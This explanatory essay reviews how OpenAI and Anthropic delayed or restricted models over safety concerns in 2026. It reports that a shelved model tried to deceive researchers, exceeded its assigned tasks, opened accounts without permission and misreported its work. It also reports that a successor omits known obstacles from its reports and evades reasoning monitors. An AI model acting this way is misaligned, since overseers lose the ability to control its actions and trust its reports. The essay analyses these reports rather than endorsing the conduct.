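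On September 1, OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human help, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI’s Critical cyber threshold* (2026). OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards for such a model even during development. OpenAI restricted Astra's cyber capabilities in particular. Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get them in full.

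In October OpenAI released a second model at the Critical level, GPT-6.1 Terra, to most of its paying users, with the protections it had built for Astra. Terra cost half as much as its predecessor. The protections therefore didn't stop OpenAI from selling a cheap product to a mass market, presumably because few customers want to break into well-defended computers. One of OpenAI's examples of work for Terra is copying invoices into accounting software, which a ban on hacking doesn't affect. Security firms that want to test their own defences probably lose more.

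Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was a bigger sacrifice. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the model was due in October and was much better at working without human help. In internal tests, however, it tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI's public explanation was that the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done.

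Customers would notice those faults. A business doesn't want an agent that opens accounts without permission and then misreports it, so OpenAI might have held the model back even if it cared only about sales. The decision is good evidence that companies will delay a product for safety problems that also make it a worse product, but much weaker evidence that they will do so for problems that affect only outsiders.

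The delay was also short. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, about seven weeks after shelving its predecessor. In its safety report, as quoted by thezvi, OpenAI says the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. No comparable figures are public for the shelved model, so outsiders can't tell how much safer its replacement is.

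OpenAI also changed its methods. In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, and it resumed training only after cutting off their internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says its new safety requirements slow down releases. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes the company as saying the September pause came at a "real competitive cost", which OpenAI hasn't quantified.

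### Anthropic's six weeks

On November 30, eleven days after its shares began trading, Anthropic announced that it had moved the start of training for its next model from November to January. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, quotes Amodei calling a six-week delay "very substantial". Such a delay would use up about a third of a four-month lead. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* adds that the company paused the general release of new frontier models and that Amodei called the resulting delays costly.

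Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened, Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. The rise doesn't clearly support the hopeful reading, because investors may not have been rewarding caution. Tech Trenches points out that a major index was adding the stock that day, which forces some funds to buy it. The news also wasn't entirely new. Anthropic had told investors in October that it was delaying a training run by more than a month, and had warned that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors".

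The blog's main complaint is that outsiders can't check the delay, since only Anthropic knows when it had planned to start and when it will. Its author still believes there was some delay, because a false statement to investors is risky. Nobody can check what the delay achieved either, at least until the model exists.

Amodei thinks competition can encourage restraint as well as punish it, an effect he calls a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Employees see a benefit here that customers may not, which gives constrained AI an advantage few makers of scorecards had. However, the evidence is his own account, and he concedes that the method works best for the leading company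 and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers, among the people Amodei hopes to impress, have broken with Anthropic, and that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that it is not a safe AI lab.

A better measure of the effect of competition is the gap between what Amodei wants for everyone and what his company does alone. He proposes that all developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic's own 14-day wait is an experiment and doesn't cover exactly the same models, but the four- to sixfold difference is roughly what one would expect from a company that fears falling behind.

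OpenAI makes a similar case for common rules in *People must remain in control of the future*, also from November 30. Its proposal would limit how far AI capabilities may exceed people's and require developers to prove they have adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Mint quotes OpenAI's argument that shared standards are needed so that more cautious companies are not at "a competitive disadvantage". Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that the proposal doesn't specify who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Amodei wants public agencies or licensed testers to be able to block a model. Anthropic plans its own policy on the pace of development by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

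Every sacrifice in these examples was a delay, a change in working methods or a restriction on a narrow function. A lender that chooses an EBM over a tabular foundation model, by contrast, accepts a model that may stay less accurate for as long as the lender uses it. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has accepted a permanently weaker flagship model, so their conduct can't show whether a company would do that voluntarily.

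If companies and governments did agree on such a limit, they would need a way to check each other's compliance. Dalrymple and colleagues think that guaranteed safe AI could help, because rivals who don't trust each other could still check the same proof. They compare this with nuclear treaties, which depend on each side being able to verify what the other is doing. A proof could establish that a particular system meets the agreed specification, but the parties would still need inspectors to check that the company has no other system in training.
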